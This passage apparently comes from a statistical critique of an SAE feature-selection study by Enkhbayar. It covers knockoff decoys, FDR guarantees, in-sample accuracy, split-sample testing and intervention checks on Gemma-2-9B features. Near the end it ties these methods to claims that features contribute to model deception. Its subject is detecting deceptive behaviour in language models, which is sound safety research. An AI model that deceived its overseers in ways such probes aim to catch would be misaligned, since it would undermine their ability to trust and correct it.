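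The test may also have been too weak to find all the useful features. Enkhbayar used the simplest way of making decoys, which Candès and colleagues warn has very low power with many features, because each decoy is almost a copy of its original. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were not. If useless features split evenly between the two groups, about 180 of the positive scores came from useless features and at least 152, give or take about 19, came from useful ones. The list of 129 probably contains about 117 useful features, so it may be missing some.

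The paper's measures of separation don't help either, because Enkhbayar selected features by their scores and then compared the same scores between the selected and rejected features. The means differed by 1.79 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Selecting the top quarter of 512 random draws from a single normal distribution would give a difference of about 2.7.

Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative scores as "actively misleading" for the task. But under the method's assumptions, useless features will have negative scores half the time, and some of those scores will be far below zero.

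The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is also weak evidence, because Enkhbayar measured it on the training data. A least-squares classifier trained on 4,096 random labels, with 1,024 unrelated, normally distributed inputs, would fit about 72% of those labels correctly. The penalty on coefficients would lower that figure, but only a test on new reviews could show how much of the 77.4% reflects a real relationship between the features and the label.

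### Normal decoys for sparse activations

The 10% guarantee requires the analyst to know the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar's decoys approximately match the features' means and correlations, but they are built as if the features were normally distributed. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the top ten features fired on only 5% of the texts. Its decoy would hardly ever be exactly zero and could be negative, so the two aren't interchangeable. The paper's abstract mentions the normal model, but its list of contributions says that the guarantee makes "no assumptions about feature independence or normality", which is wrong for decoys built this way.

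Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) prove in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the possible excess in the FDR grows with the error in the assumed distribution of each feature given the others. These are worst-case bounds, so the excess in practice may be much smaller.

In simulations from *Deep Knockoffs* (2018), decoys of this kind controlled the FDR for several distributions, including one modelled on genetic data, but failed for two others. In one of the failures, 30 of the 100 variables in each observation shared a single random value and the other 70 were zero. SAE activations are also mostly zeros, though real features don't all fire with the same strength.

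Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, prove that decoys drawn from a normal distribution can control the FDR as the sample grows, even for variables that take only two values, if the scores depend only on means and covariances. But their proof doesn't cover the penalised logistic regression that Enkhbayar used, and it gives no guarantee for a fixed sample size.

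An analyst can check this with a method described in *Deep Knockoffs*. The analyst keeps the real activations, picks some features, and generates artificial labels that depend only on those features. Because the right answer is known, the analyst can then run the whole selection procedure and count the false selections. Repeating this many times gives the actual FDR for activations like these. It is also worthwhile to redraw the decoys. *Deep Knockoffs* redrew them 100 times on HIV data, and the number of findings varied, with fairly unstable selections for some methods. Enkhbayar reports results from a single random seed.

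Even if the list is accurate, it concerns sentiment and doesn't directly support conclusions about deception. Knockoffs also wouldn't remove a confound such as having only one wording per instruction.

### Selecting on one set of prompts and testing on another

A simpler approach is to split the prompts, as recommended earlier for choosing a layer. The analyst picks a shortlist of features on one set of prompts and tests only those features on another. This avoids exaggerated differences and greatly reduces the number of tests. With a shortlist of 20 features, the Bonferroni threshold is p < 0.0025 instead of p < 0.0000015.

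This makes even the study with ten prompts per condition workable, though barely. With five prompts per condition in the second set, the labels can be assigned in 252 ways. The first set has already fixed the direction of each difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or 0.004. The analyst could test up to 12 features with Bonferroni, but to reach significance each would have to separate the five honest prompts from the five deceptive ones perfectly.

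In larger studies, splitting the data reduces power somewhat. Suppose a feature has a 50% chance of passing Bonferroni when the analyst tests all 32,768 features on all the prompts. If the analyst instead uses half of the prompts to pick the top 20 features and the other half to test them, the feature has about a 35% chance of getting through both stages, assuming independent features and normally distributed statistics.

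That is often a reasonable trade-off. The analyst needs no model of the activations and can choose the shortlist in any way, including by reading feature descriptions and looking at plots. Knockoffs use all the data and can show which features add information beyond the others, but they depend on good decoys. Enkhbayar dismisses validation on other datasets as expensive and often infeasible, but it would have been easy here because the study used only part of the available training data.

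Ideally, the second set also uses new topics and new instruction wordings, so that a feature that responds to only one wording doesn't pass twice.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether changing a feature changes what the model does. They selected features on 7,063 prompts, applying the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each task, and measured the effects of changing them on 1,755 other prompts. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the task's top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

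Guo and colleagues picked that example after seeing the results, but they found the same pattern across four model-SAE pairs. Features chosen by the estimated effect of intervening on them had larger average effects on the second set of prompts than features chosen by correlation with the output. An analyst who wants to claim that a feature contributes to deception should therefore switch the feature off while running the model on the second set and see whether its answers change.
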